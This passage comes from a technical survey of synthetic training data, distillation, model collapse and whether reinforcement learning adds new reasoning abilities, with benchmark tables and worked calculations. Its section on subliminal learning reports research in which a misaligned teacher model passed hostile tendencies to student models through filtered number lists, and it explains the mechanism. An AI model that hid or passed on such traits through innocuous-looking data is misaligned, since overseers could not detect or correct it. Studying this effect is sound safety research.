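| One rewrite | 10 | 27.4% |
| Ten different rewrites | 1 | 28.9% |

One rewrite added 3.6 points with the same number of passes, and ten different rewrites added another 1.6. The experiment compared rewriting with repeating the same text, so it doesn't show that a rewrite is worth as much as a new human document. Moonshot used at most two rewrites of each large collection in the final corpus. It lists invented facts, unintended toxicity and scaling to very large collections as open problems.

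The rewriting model may also have added facts. If it knew more than the early Kimi K2 and the check missed some of that added knowledge, part of the gain would be ordinary distillation. Yang's Stanford thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), removed this possibility by having a model generate extra pretraining text from a fixed human corpus, with no instruction-tuned model as teacher. Yang reports that the model's basic capabilities still improved.

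### How a rewrite adds value without new facts

Suppose an encyclopedia article includes the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932 and replaced a ferry." A model trained on it learns to predict "ferry" after a mention of the bridge. The sentence might be rewritten as a question and answer about how people crossed the river before 1932, which would train the model to recall the same fact from a question about the river. The rewrite adds no facts to the corpus, but the model can use this one in more situations.

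Rewriting can also make a document easier to learn from. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, give the example of a solution that opens with its final answer. Its author worked out the answer before moving it to the top, but a model trained on the page has to predict the answer before seeing any of the working. A solution written by a model puts the steps in an order that a model can follow. Abdin and colleagues add that a fact found only in web forums may seem out of place in a chat, so rewriting it in the style of a chat makes it easier for the model to recall there.

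The essay *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* describes this as storing computation. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, so games played by a strong chess program contain no information beyond the rules. A network trained on those games still learns to play well because each move records the result of a long search the network would otherwise have to run. AlphaGo Zero used the same principle.

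Selection adds little outside information by comparison. Choosing one response out of 1,024 adds at most $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits.

The extra computation is easy to see in the training data for the K2-Horizon models (no relation to Kimi K2) from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi. The institute added questions to the end of its best web pages, such as how often the letter "g" appears on the page, and a program computed the exact answers. The information was already in each page, but few people would ever write it down.

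### Phi-4 and its teacher

In December 2024 Microsoft released Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model trained mainly on synthetic text. Its main teacher was OpenAI's much more capable GPT-4o, but Phi-4 did better on two of the tests in the table. HumanEval tests programming.

| Test | Phi-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56.1% | 50.6% |
| MATH | 80.4% | 74.6% |
| MMLU | 84.8% | 88.1% |
| HumanEval | 82.6% | 90.6% |
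| IF-Eval | 63.0% | 84.8% |
| SimpleQA | 3.0% | 39.4% |

Such results could be inflated if test questions had leaked into the training data. Microsoft therefore also tested Phi-4 on the American AMC mathematics competitions of November 2024, held after it had collected that data. Abdin and colleagues report that Phi-4 outperformed much larger models there too.

Phi-4's training included several kinds of amplification. For questions without reliable solutions, Microsoft had a model answer each one several times and took the most common answer as correct. It dropped questions as too easy if every answer agreed, and as too hard or unclear if the answers varied widely. It also ran programs against tests and had models criticise and revise their own drafts. The raw material came from people, and Microsoft found that questions written by people were substantially more useful than synthetic ones.

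After pretraining, Microsoft also looked for single tokens that decided whether a solution succeeded. It sampled many continuations from different points in a solution and checked their answers to see where the chance of success jumped or fell. It then trained Phi-4 to prefer the token that raised the chance. The method used problems the model solved between 20% and 80% of the time.

Phi-4 outscored its teacher in mathematics and science, but it did not beat the best available system. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length, had already scored well above Phi-4 on GPQA's hardest questions. Microsoft treats such models as a separate class because they cost far more to run.

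Pretraining experiments also show what synthetic text leaves out. Microsoft trained a 13-billion-parameter model without ordinary web pages and compared it with the earlier Phi-3-medium, which was trained on a mixture of web and synthetic text. The table gives the score differences in points. TriviaQA is a test of factual trivia questions.

| Training text | MATH | HumanEval | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
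| Synthetic | +4.9 | +12.1 | +0.8 | −14.8 |
| Half synthetic, half rewritten web pages | +8.1 | +13.3 | +0.3 | −7.7 |

Models trained only on synthetic text improved at reasoning, but their factual knowledge fell sharply and they made up more facts. Adding rewritten web pages recovered about half of the lost knowledge. The new synthetic data was better than what Phi-3 had used, so the gains don't come only from leaving out web pages. The final mixture was 40% synthetic text, 15% rewritten web pages, 15% web pages, 20% code, and 10% books, academic papers and similar sources. Some mixtures with more synthetic text had slightly higher average scores, but Microsoft gave up a little reasoning to keep more knowledge.

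### Ten trillion synthetic tokens

By 2026 some developers were using synthetic text on a scale close to that of the web. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes over 8 trillion synthetic tokens prepared for a model that trained on 17 trillion tokens. About 6.5 trillion of the synthetic tokens were rewritten web text. Korea's SK Telecom used stronger open models alongside its own to write new data, according to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

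*K2-Horizon* (2026) gives the fullest account. About 10 trillion of the 22 trillion tokens in its pretraining corpus are synthetic. Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote solutions with reasoning traces for 250 million mathematics problems. GPT-OSS also generated 259 million programming tasks. Both models are much smaller than the largest K2-Horizon model, which has 375 billion parameters.

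The team checked very little of this text. They removed text with widespread faults, such as endless repetition, but didn't compare the mathematics solutions with an answer key or run the programs. They reasoned that a page of working with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of useful tokens, so discarding it would do more harm than good.

Microsoft took nearly the opposite view for Phi-4, finding that small errors in a source document could badly damage the synthetic text derived from it. Both views may be right, because an error in one solution appears once among many correct solutions, while an error in a source is repeated in every exercise and discussion built on it. Random and consistent verifier mistakes differ in the same way.

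The K2-Horizon team worried more about sameness, because a model repeatedly asked for a programming problem writes similar ones. The team therefore added to each request a random algorithm, a snippet of real code, and a random difficulty, style and subject. They measured variety by compressing the results, since repetitive text compresses better, and found that the best collections were about as varied as human text.

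Their experiments on mixtures also cast doubt on the common practice of using small models to test training data. Of three mixtures, the one that did best in a 1.5-billion-parameter model was predicted to do worst at 32 billion. Synthetic mathematics and question-answering text helped small models quickly and then stopped helping, while web text became more useful as models grew. The predicted gap was only about two points, and the ranking at 32 billion is an extrapolation. Still, Alibaba used small models to choose Qwen3's mixture, and a frontier developer can't assume that synthetic text will help its largest model as much as it helps a small one.

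### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

Earlier models can also teach through the next-token probabilities they assign to human-written documents. In experiments by Busbridge and colleagues at Apple, the advantage of such a teacher disappeared once the student had enough data or compute.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that after some phrase the next word is "so" 60% of the time. A student that has seen the phrase $n$ times estimates this share from what it has seen, with an average squared error of $0.24/n$. A teacher that gives 65% has a squared error of $0.0025$, however much text the student reads. With a weight $\alpha$ on the teacher, the student learns to predict

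$$(1-\alpha)\,\hat{p} + \alpha\, q,$$

where $\hat{p}$ is its own estimate from the text and $q$ is the teacher's probability.

| Times seen | Error from text alone | Error from the teacher alone | Error from the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.0100 | 0.0025 | 0.0020 |
| 96 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0013 |
| 2,400 | 0.00010 | 0.0025 | 0.000096 |

When data is scarce, the teacher's estimate is better than the student's because it already averages over many examples. The student's own estimate improves as it trains on more text, while the teacher's error stays the same, so a student that only copies the teacher eventually does worse than one that learns from the text. Mixing the two remains slightly better than using text alone, but by 2,400 examples the difference is about 4%. The same trade-off applies to real language, although phrases rarely repeat exactly and a network of limited size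 can't learn every probability.

The calculation also suggests that a poor teacher can help if it gets a small weight. At 24 examples, a teacher that is wrong by 20 percentage points should get a weight of 0.2, which reduces the error from 0.010 to 0.008. The better teacher in the table should get a weight of 0.8.

### When a stronger teacher stops helping

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, found much the same pattern in real models. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens with each of 24 teachers, and tried several weights for each student-teacher pair. The table gives the average improvement on 15 tests, as a percentage of the score without a teacher.

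| Size of teacher | Teacher trained on 30 billion tokens | 100 billion | 300 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 1.3% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 1.4% | 1.9% | 4.3% |
| 3.8 billion | 2.6% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| 8.0 billion | 4.3% | 3.2% | 2.8% |

Teachers smaller than the student and trained on less text still improved it, usually with a weight of 0.2. A teacher with the same size and amount of training as the student improved it by 1.5%, although the two differed only in their random starting point and the order of their data. This matters at the frontier, where the best available teacher is usually last year's weaker model. Only the weakest teachers, trained on 10 billion tokens, made the student worse on all three of the study's measures.

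The right-hand column is more surprising. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the largest scored best but helped the student less than the two medium-sized ones, though the student still did better than with no teacher. The figures are noisy, and choosing the best weight from the test results inflates all of them, so the exact order may not hold up.

The gains are also small. The student averaged 40.1% without a teacher, and the best teacher raised that by less than two points. That teacher was the same size as the student but scored 43.2% by training on six times as much text, and the student didn't match it.

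Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation*, saw a similar reversal with a 0.4-billion-parameter student. They measured bits per byte, the average amount of information the model needs to predict each byte of text, where lower is better. The student scored 0.896 without a teacher, 0.871 with teachers of 1.3 or 2.0 billion parameters, and 0.873 with one of 3.9 billion.

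Huang and colleagues suspected that the student was too limited to imitate the best teacher. To test this, they had the student carry its final internal state from one token to the next, which added about 3% more parameters. This version improved from 0.860 to 0.851 as the teachers grew and never got worse. That supports their explanation, but they caution that they haven't shown the differences to be statistically significant.

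A mismatch can do more damage when the student writes the text, as in Xiaomi's experiment where a much larger teacher destroyed the student's mathematical ability.

### Model collapse

The best-known argument against training on model output is that errors build up from one generation to the next. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) calls the result model collapse. In the basic case, each model trains only on text generated by the previous model.

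Rare material disappears first. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain fact, and each model writes 1,000 documents to train the next. On average one will mention the fact, but there is a 37% chance that none will, in which case the next model can't learn the fact or pass it on. The chance that the fact has been lost rises to 73% after five generations and 84% after ten, even if every model exactly matches the frequencies in its training data.

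Shumailov and colleagues give two more causes. A model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and its training may not find the best version it could represent. Later models learn these errors as if they were facts. In time, the output becomes narrow and bears little resemblance to the original text. In their language-model experiment, they repeatedly fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model on the previous model's output, and quality declined. When they kept 10% of the original text in each round, quality declined only slightly.

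Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) took up that point in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They compared replacing the old data in each generation with adding the new synthetic data to it. For linear regression, the simplest case, they calculated the error exactly. If $E$ is the error of the first model, the error of the $n$th is

$$nE \quad \text{with replacement, and} \quad E\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \cdots + \tfrac{1}{n^2}\right) \quad \text{with accumulation.}$$

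The error grows without limit if each generation's data replaces the earlier data, but it never exceeds $\pi^2/6$ (about 1.64) times the original error if the data accumulates. Small language models trained on children's stories also got worse with replacement but not with accumulation. Accumulated data grows with every generation, so later models need more computing power. Avoiding collapse only means that the next model is not much worse, whereas a developer wants it to be better.

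Checking the data can help with that. Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained models on generated solutions to a matrix problem and on generated news summaries. Performance fell when they used all the generated data, but using a verifier to select examples prevented the drop, even when the verifier was imperfect. But a verifier can only filter what a model has written, so it can reject a false statement about a rare fact but can't restore a fact that no document mentions.

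### The conditions that real pipelines meet

Real pipelines avoid the worst case because they keep human text. Over half of K2-Horizon's corpus is not synthetic, Phi-4 used web pages, books and code, and Moonshot's rewrites each started from an existing document. Qwen3 was trained on both its predecessors' writing and a large amount of newly transcribed human text. *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* even dismisses collapse results as irrelevant to real training because nobody training a real model discards all the real data.

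That goes slightly too far. Developers can't always tell which text is human, and the web pages used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base included answers generated by OpenAI models. Models can also begin to lose rare knowledge in one generation, before anything like a collapse. Phi-4's drop on TriviaQA when trained on purely synthetic text is a mild example, although Microsoft had aimed that text at reasoning and would have expected some loss of trivia.

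Pipelines meet the second condition, verification, less consistently. Microsoft ran code and took majority votes, and Moonshot compared each rewrite with its source. Most of K2-Horizon's synthetic text went unchecked, and Alibaba doesn't describe checking the answers in the text Qwen2.5 wrote. Qwen3's main protection was probably the human-written text and the selection of documents by quality.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

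Some traits that a student model inherits are easy to spot in the training text, while others leave no visible sign there. In one visible case, 73% of the programming tasks GPT-OSS wrote for K2-Horizon ended by wishing the reader good luck, and the team deleted the phrase.

Cloud and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful traits also passed on. The researchers generated number lists with a model that had become hostile in general after being trained to write insecure code, then removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Models trained on the remaining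 numbers gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, compared with almost none from control models.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. A short calculation shows why shared starting weights matter. Let both start from weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's later training add a small change $\Delta$. For any input, the teacher's output then changes by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ describes how the output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to match that output, its weights change by

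$$\eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta, \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta \cdot \left(\eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta\right) = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, and usually moves towards it, whatever the input was about. With different starting weights, $\Delta$ has no such meaning for the student. The proof covers one small step, while real fine-tuning takes many.

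Schrodi and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with open models in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*. They traced most of it to the few tokens that teachers with different preferences would have written differently. Leaving these tokens out of the training loss stopped most of the transfer, and paraphrasing the prompts was usually enough to suppress it too.

A new base model normally starts from fresh random weights, which makes this an unlikely route from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. The risk is greater in later stages of training, because the teacher and student often descend from the same model, as they did in R1's second fine-tuning and in Xiaomi's merging of specialists. A specialist's closeness to its student helps it teach mathematics well, but could also help it pass on an unintended preference or fault.

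## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Distillation passes on a teacher's abilities, and sometimes its faults, so it needs a strong teacher. In the pipelines behind DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V4, reinforcement learning (RL) produced that teacher. A developer's ability to keep reaching new frontiers this way therefore depends on what RL does to a model. It may teach the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may only make the model more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME is consistent with either explanation, because both figures measure single-attempt accuracy.

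### The argument for a ceiling

RL with a verifier raises the probability of right answers that the model itself has produced. Let $s$ be the model's chance of solving a problem before training and $s'$ its chance afterwards. If training maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, the ideal result multiplies the odds of success by a constant $m$, which is larger when the penalty is weaker:

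$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = m\,\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

A problem that the model solves 5% of the time has odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying the odds by $m = 76$ raises them to 4 to 1, a success rate of 80%. The same $m$ raises a success rate of one in a billion to only about 76 in a billion, and leaves a rate of zero at zero.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, point out that a language model gives every token some probability, so it could in principle produce any answer. But many correct answers are so improbable that nobody would ever sample them. If RL did only what the formula describes, repeated rounds of RL and distillation could bring success rates close to 100% on problems that the base model could already solve in a practical number of attempts. Other problems would remain unsolved for many rounds.

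The formula treats each problem separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them. Training on one problem can therefore raise or lower the success rate on another, and only experiments can show which happens more.

### Measuring success over many attempts

Most of these experiments compare a model's pass@k before and after RL, with $k$ in the hundreds or thousands. Making exactly $k$ attempts per problem gives a noisy estimate. Researchers instead make $n \ge k$ attempts, count the $c$ right ones, and average the following over all problems:

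$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. With 3 right answers in 16 attempts, pass@4 is $1 - 715/1820 \approx 0.61$. The simpler formula $1-(1-p)^k$ with $p = 3/16$ gives 0.56, and its estimates are too low on average.

Suppose a base model can solve 90 of 100 problems, each with a 5% chance per attempt. After RL, it can solve only 70, but each with an 80% chance per attempt.

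| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 56.0% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 69.9% |
| 16 | 50.4% | 70.0% |
| 30 | 70.7% | 70.0% |
| 256 | 90.0% | 70.0% |

RL makes this model twelve times better on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes the RL model at 30 attempts. A developer who built a training set from the RL model's correct answers would have solutions to 70 problems, while sampling the base model 256 times per problem would yield solutions to all 90.

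### The first large test

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found crossings of this kind in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and the 7, 14 and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base models with versions that other researchers had trained by GRPO on problems from GSM8K and MATH. On six tests, with up to 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem, the RL versions solved more problems at small $k$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew. On Minerva, a test of scientific and mathematical problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its RL version at 128 attempts.

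The RL versions also solved few problems that their base models had not. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL version solved 19, all of them among the 23.

Yue and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
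|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, pass@1 rose 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the new ones, while pass@256 on the new problems fell by more than 4. The model was probably overfitting to a small training set by then, so the decline may reflect this run more than RL in general. The base model also did not overtake the RL-trained models in every comparison. On MATH-500, the models trained with each of the six RL algorithms scored 0.2 to 1.2 points above the base model at 256 attempts, although the base model already solved 96.2% of the problems, which left little room for improvement.

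By contrast, the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from R1's reasoning traces, scored well above its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every value of $k$ tested. Yue and colleagues concluded that a stronger teacher can give a student new ways of reasoning, while RL as currently practised keeps a model within the limits of its base.

This finding matters more for small models than for frontier models. R1's abilities came from a much larger base model and from RL. If RL adds no new abilities, distillation can spread the largest base model's abilities to other models, but a developer still needs a better base model to exceed them.

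Yue and colleagues also asked why AlphaGo Zero had not run into such a limit. AlphaGo Zero started from random attempts, but text offers too many possibilities for RL to start that way, so a language model needs pretraining to guide it towards plausible answers. That guidance also keeps the model from exploring unusual answers. The paper was a best-paper runner-up at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

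### Lucky guesses

When $k$ is high, a model can succeed by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. Among GSM8K questions solved in under 5% of attempts, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On AIME, after removing problems guessable without reasoning, they found sound solutions from the base model for five of the six problems they could judge. These samples are small, but the crossings in programming support the findings, because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

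*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) extends the objection with a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with an RL-trained version of it and found that the base model often reached right answers through flawed reasoning. They argue that RL makes sound reasoning more likely. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, so its mistakes could affect the comparison.

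### Longer training and ProRL

A second objection is that most RL runs stop too early. Yue and colleagues trained for 450 steps and left open whether a much longer run could overtake the base model. Nvidia researchers designed ProRL (2025) to test this. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned from R1's traces. To keep it exploring during a long run, they regularly replaced the reference model in the penalty term, as DeepSeek had done for R1-Zero. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL reported that the model's abilities kept expanding on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar problems but plateaued on others.

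Wu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on ProRL, later tested its models with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question and recorded which questions each model solved at least once. The table gives the results for the second ProRL model.

| Questions | Solved before and after RL | Only after RL | Only before RL | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1,349 | 9 | 62 | 127 |
| Other subjects | 1,039 | 39 | 113 | 666 |
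| Total | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |

The model lost more than three questions for each one it gained. This ratio makes RL look slightly worse than it is, because the starting model had already solved most of the questions, leaving few to gain. In mathematics, the model gained 6.6% of the questions it had missed before RL and lost 4.4% of those it had solved. In other subjects, it gained 5.5% and lost 9.8%. Some of these changes are also due to chance, since a model that solves a question once in several thousand attempts may succeed in one test and fail in the next.

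When given many attempts, the RL model matched the starting model on some tasks, fell behind on others, and stayed ahead on others. In one graph-colouring task, RL raised single-attempt success from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts both models solved every problem. In a task about counting animals' legs, RL raised single-attempt success from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model scored 40% and the RL model 30%. In three other tasks, including a harder graph-colouring one, the RL model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts. Long RL training can therefore expand the set of problems a model solves, at least in domains where the starting model is weak.

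Wu and colleagues also compared RL with supervised fine-tuning, starting from the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and training on the same problems. On Minerva, RL scored higher with one attempt, 40.8% to 36.0%. With 256 attempts, fine-tuning scored 66.9%, the base model 63.2%, and RL 55.2%. Fine-tuning matched or increased the base model's coverage on all six tests, while RL reduced it on four. The example solutions used for fine-tuning brought in information from outside the model, so this result agrees with what Yue's team found for distilled models.

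### Problems just beyond the model's reach

The choice of training problems may also explain the conflicting results. Nobody outside a developer knows exactly what data its base models were pretrained on, so outsiders have difficulty telling whether reinforcement learning added an ability or the model already had it. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of synthetic arithmetic.

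Each problem is a short story, for example about the numbers of animals in a zoo, and takes a known number of arithmetic operations to solve. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The team then ran GRPO on one of four difficulty ranges and measured pass@128. They accepted a solution only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as in the first large test. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model sometimes solved, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, both on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost always failed. Training on problems that were already familiar or far too hard did not produce the same gains. Zhang and colleagues call the productive range of difficulty the model's "edge of competence".

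A separate experiment changed the setting of the stories. When pretraining contained no simple examples in the new setting, or only 0.1%, RL failed to transfer the model's skills to it. With 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. RL could teach the model to combine familiar operations in new ways, but the model first needed some experience of the setting from pretraining.

They also divided a fixed computing budget between RL and mid-training, a stage between pretraining and RL that continues next-token prediction on more focused text. Spending most of the budget on mid-training worked best for problems with 11 to 14 operations. For the hardest problems, a modest amount of mid-training followed by heavy RL worked best, and the combination beat RL alone by 10.8%. A program generated the mid-training text in this experiment, but a frontier developer can use checked solutions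 from its earlier models, which makes distillation part of preparing a model for RL.

These models are tiny, and longer chains of known operations are only one kind of new ability. Still, the experiment explains much of the disagreement. Standard mathematics and programming tests mostly test skills that pretraining has already covered heavily, so RL has little to add. Problems that the model never solves give RL nothing to reinforce, but *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can raise the limit at large $k$.

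### Results for agents in 2026

The strongest recent evidence for a ceiling on what RL can add comes from agent tasks, which should favour RL because pretraining text contains few examples of a model using tools over many turns. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models, from 3 to 35 billion parameters, with the versions their developers had trained further. Each model made up to 128 attempts at every task in three agent benchmarks. The base models got a simple system prompt and a more forgiving way of calling tools.

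The table gives results for Google's Gemma 4 31B on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| Outcome over 128 attempts | Base model | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0% | 26.0% |
| Sometimes solved | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Further training made the model reliable at many tasks and unable to do many others. Once each model had about three attempts per task, the base model solved more tasks than the trained one. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma base model had still not overtaken its trained version at 128 attempts. Larger base models generally needed fewer attempts to overtake their trained versions, which is discouraging for developers of much larger models.

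Two choices weaken the comparison. The team switched off the trained models' explicit reasoning, which RL may have improved most. It also gave the special tool setup only to the base models, because that setup made the trained models perform worse. In addition, the models' developers have not fully disclosed their training recipes, so some of the loss may come from supervised fine-tuning rather than RL.

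A smaller experiment in the same paper isolates RL and suggests that some of the loss is avoidable. When Oh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the puzzle game Sokoban with PPO, pass@1 rose from 20.7% to 46.5%, but pass@128 fell from 76.6% to 55.0%. When they repeated the run with a higher sampling temperature on problems the model kept failing and a lower one on easy problems, pass@1 reached 61.1% and pass@128 fell only to 69.7%.

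*KARL* (2026) reports on training GLM 4.5 Air with RL to search for information. After three rounds, the best of two attempts by the trained model beat the best of sixteen by the original. *KARL* presents this as evidence of new ability, but sixteen attempts are too few to establish it. In the invented example above, one attempt after RL also beats sixteen from the base model, 56% to 50.4%, even though RL has made 20 problems unsolvable. *KARL*'s better evidence is that the model began to solve some training prompts it had previously failed, though the original model might have solved those too with more attempts.

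Results from small models are also mixed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got right only after RL. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, though the paper also reports that longer RL modestly improved reasoning. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) saw OLMo-2-1B's pass@256 on GSM8K rise from 94.5% to 96.9% during RL. They still favour the sharpening account because the base model already solved nearly every problem. On harder mathematics, Wu's team found that a model of the same family and size solved 83 questions it had missed before RL, but missed 104 it had previously solved.

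Frontier systems made large advances in mathematics in 2026, but these advances cannot settle whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities. Developers also changed the base models, the amount of computation and the tools, and any of these changes could explain why the newer systems solved problems that earlier ones never did.

### Conditions for self-improvement

Theorists have asked when a model can improve using only its own evaluations of its responses. Huang and colleagues define sharpening as shifting a model towards the responses it is more certain about. This helps only if those responses also tend to be its best. The model must also find them, which can take a lot of computation because there are so many possible texts.

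A simple way to sharpen a model is to raise its probabilities to a power and rescale them to sum to 1. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of two wrong answers 30%. Raising these probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling increases the right answer's share to 61%. If the right answer starts at 30% and one of the wrong answers at 40%, the right answer falls to 19%. Sharpening a model this way pushes it towards always succeeding on some problems and never succeeding on others. RL with a perfect verifier ideally raises the probability of the right answer in both cases, as long as the model sometimes produces it.

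Experiments confirm that RL differs from sharpening the base model's distribution. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), researchers had a base model write the text but substituted the RL model's top choice of token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of RL's gain. Sharpening did not consistently recover the gain on AIME. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that such sharpening beat ordinary low-temperature sampling only when the base model already suited the task.

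*Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports that most of the tokens RL favours were already among the base model's leading candidates at the same point in the text. But a solution contains hundreds of token choices, and a series of individually plausible choices can produce a solution that the base model would almost never write.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) considers a model that selects among its own answers. The generation–verification gap is the improvement in accuracy that the selection brings. Suppose the model is right with probability $p$, and accepts a fraction $a$ of its right answers and a fraction $f$ of its wrong ones. The gap is

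$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)f} - p,$$

which is positive only if $a > f$. With $p = 0.6$, $a = 0.8$ and $f = 0.5$, selection raises accuracy from 60% to about 71%. A model that accepts right and wrong answers equally often gains nothing, however many samples it draws.

The measured gaps vary widely. On GSM8K, with three ways of checking combined, the relative gap in Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family was 9.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model, −5.6% for the 14-billion one and 6.1% for the 72-billion one. The negative gap means that the 14-billion model's checking made its answers worse. A developer can't assume that a larger model will check its own work well enough for the loop to work.

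An outside verifier removes this condition. However, *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a theoretical result showing that, in many cases, RL can succeed only if the base model already covers the desired answers well.

### From reliable steps to long tasks

The ceiling argument is about whether a model can solve a task at all, but success on a long task also depends on how reliably the model completes each step. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a mistake at any of them ruins the result, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. At 99% per step, it finishes about 82% of the time. For a task with 200 steps, the same improvement raises the probability of finishing from less than one in a billion to about 13%.

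| Chance of getting each step right | 20 steps, one attempt | 200 steps, one attempt | 200 steps, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | less than one in a billion | about two in ten million |
| 99% | 82% | 13% | nearly 100% |

Raising single-step accuracy from 90% to 99% is pure sharpening, since the model could already do each step, but it makes the 200-step task a new ability by any practical test, including pass@256. A developer can then apply RL directly to the long task, because the model now completes it often enough to earn rewards. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend periodically retesting hard problems, some of which will have come within the improved model's reach.

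*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that RL builds new chains of reasoning by making their component steps reliable. The arithmetic experiment supports this, because training on problems with 11 to 14 operations helped the model solve problems with 15 to 20. But RL doesn't always have this effect, since the agent tasks also took several steps and coverage still fell on many of them.

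A model can't complete a task if it always fails at one kind of step the task requires. RL could cause such a failure by reducing the model's success rate on that step from low to zero, even while making the model more reliable on all the others. A developer could limit the damage by keeping earlier versions of the model and collecting training solutions from them too. In the invented example with 100 problems, the base model would supply solutions to the 20 that its RL version could no longer solve.

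## Experiments on whether a student can pass its teacher

Reinforcement learning (RL) determines how good a teacher becomes, but the next model also depends on distillation, which can lose some of the teacher's ability or add to it. Researchers have trained several students that scored higher than their teachers, which is possible because students don't copy their teachers exactly.

### Born-again networks and weak supervisors

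In 2018 Tommaso Furlanello and colleagues trained image classifiers and language models to match the outputs of teachers with the same design. The students, which they called born-again networks, started from fresh random weights, and many outperformed their teachers. Lu and Liu later saw a similar gain in pretraining when the teacher and student were the same size and had the same amount of training.

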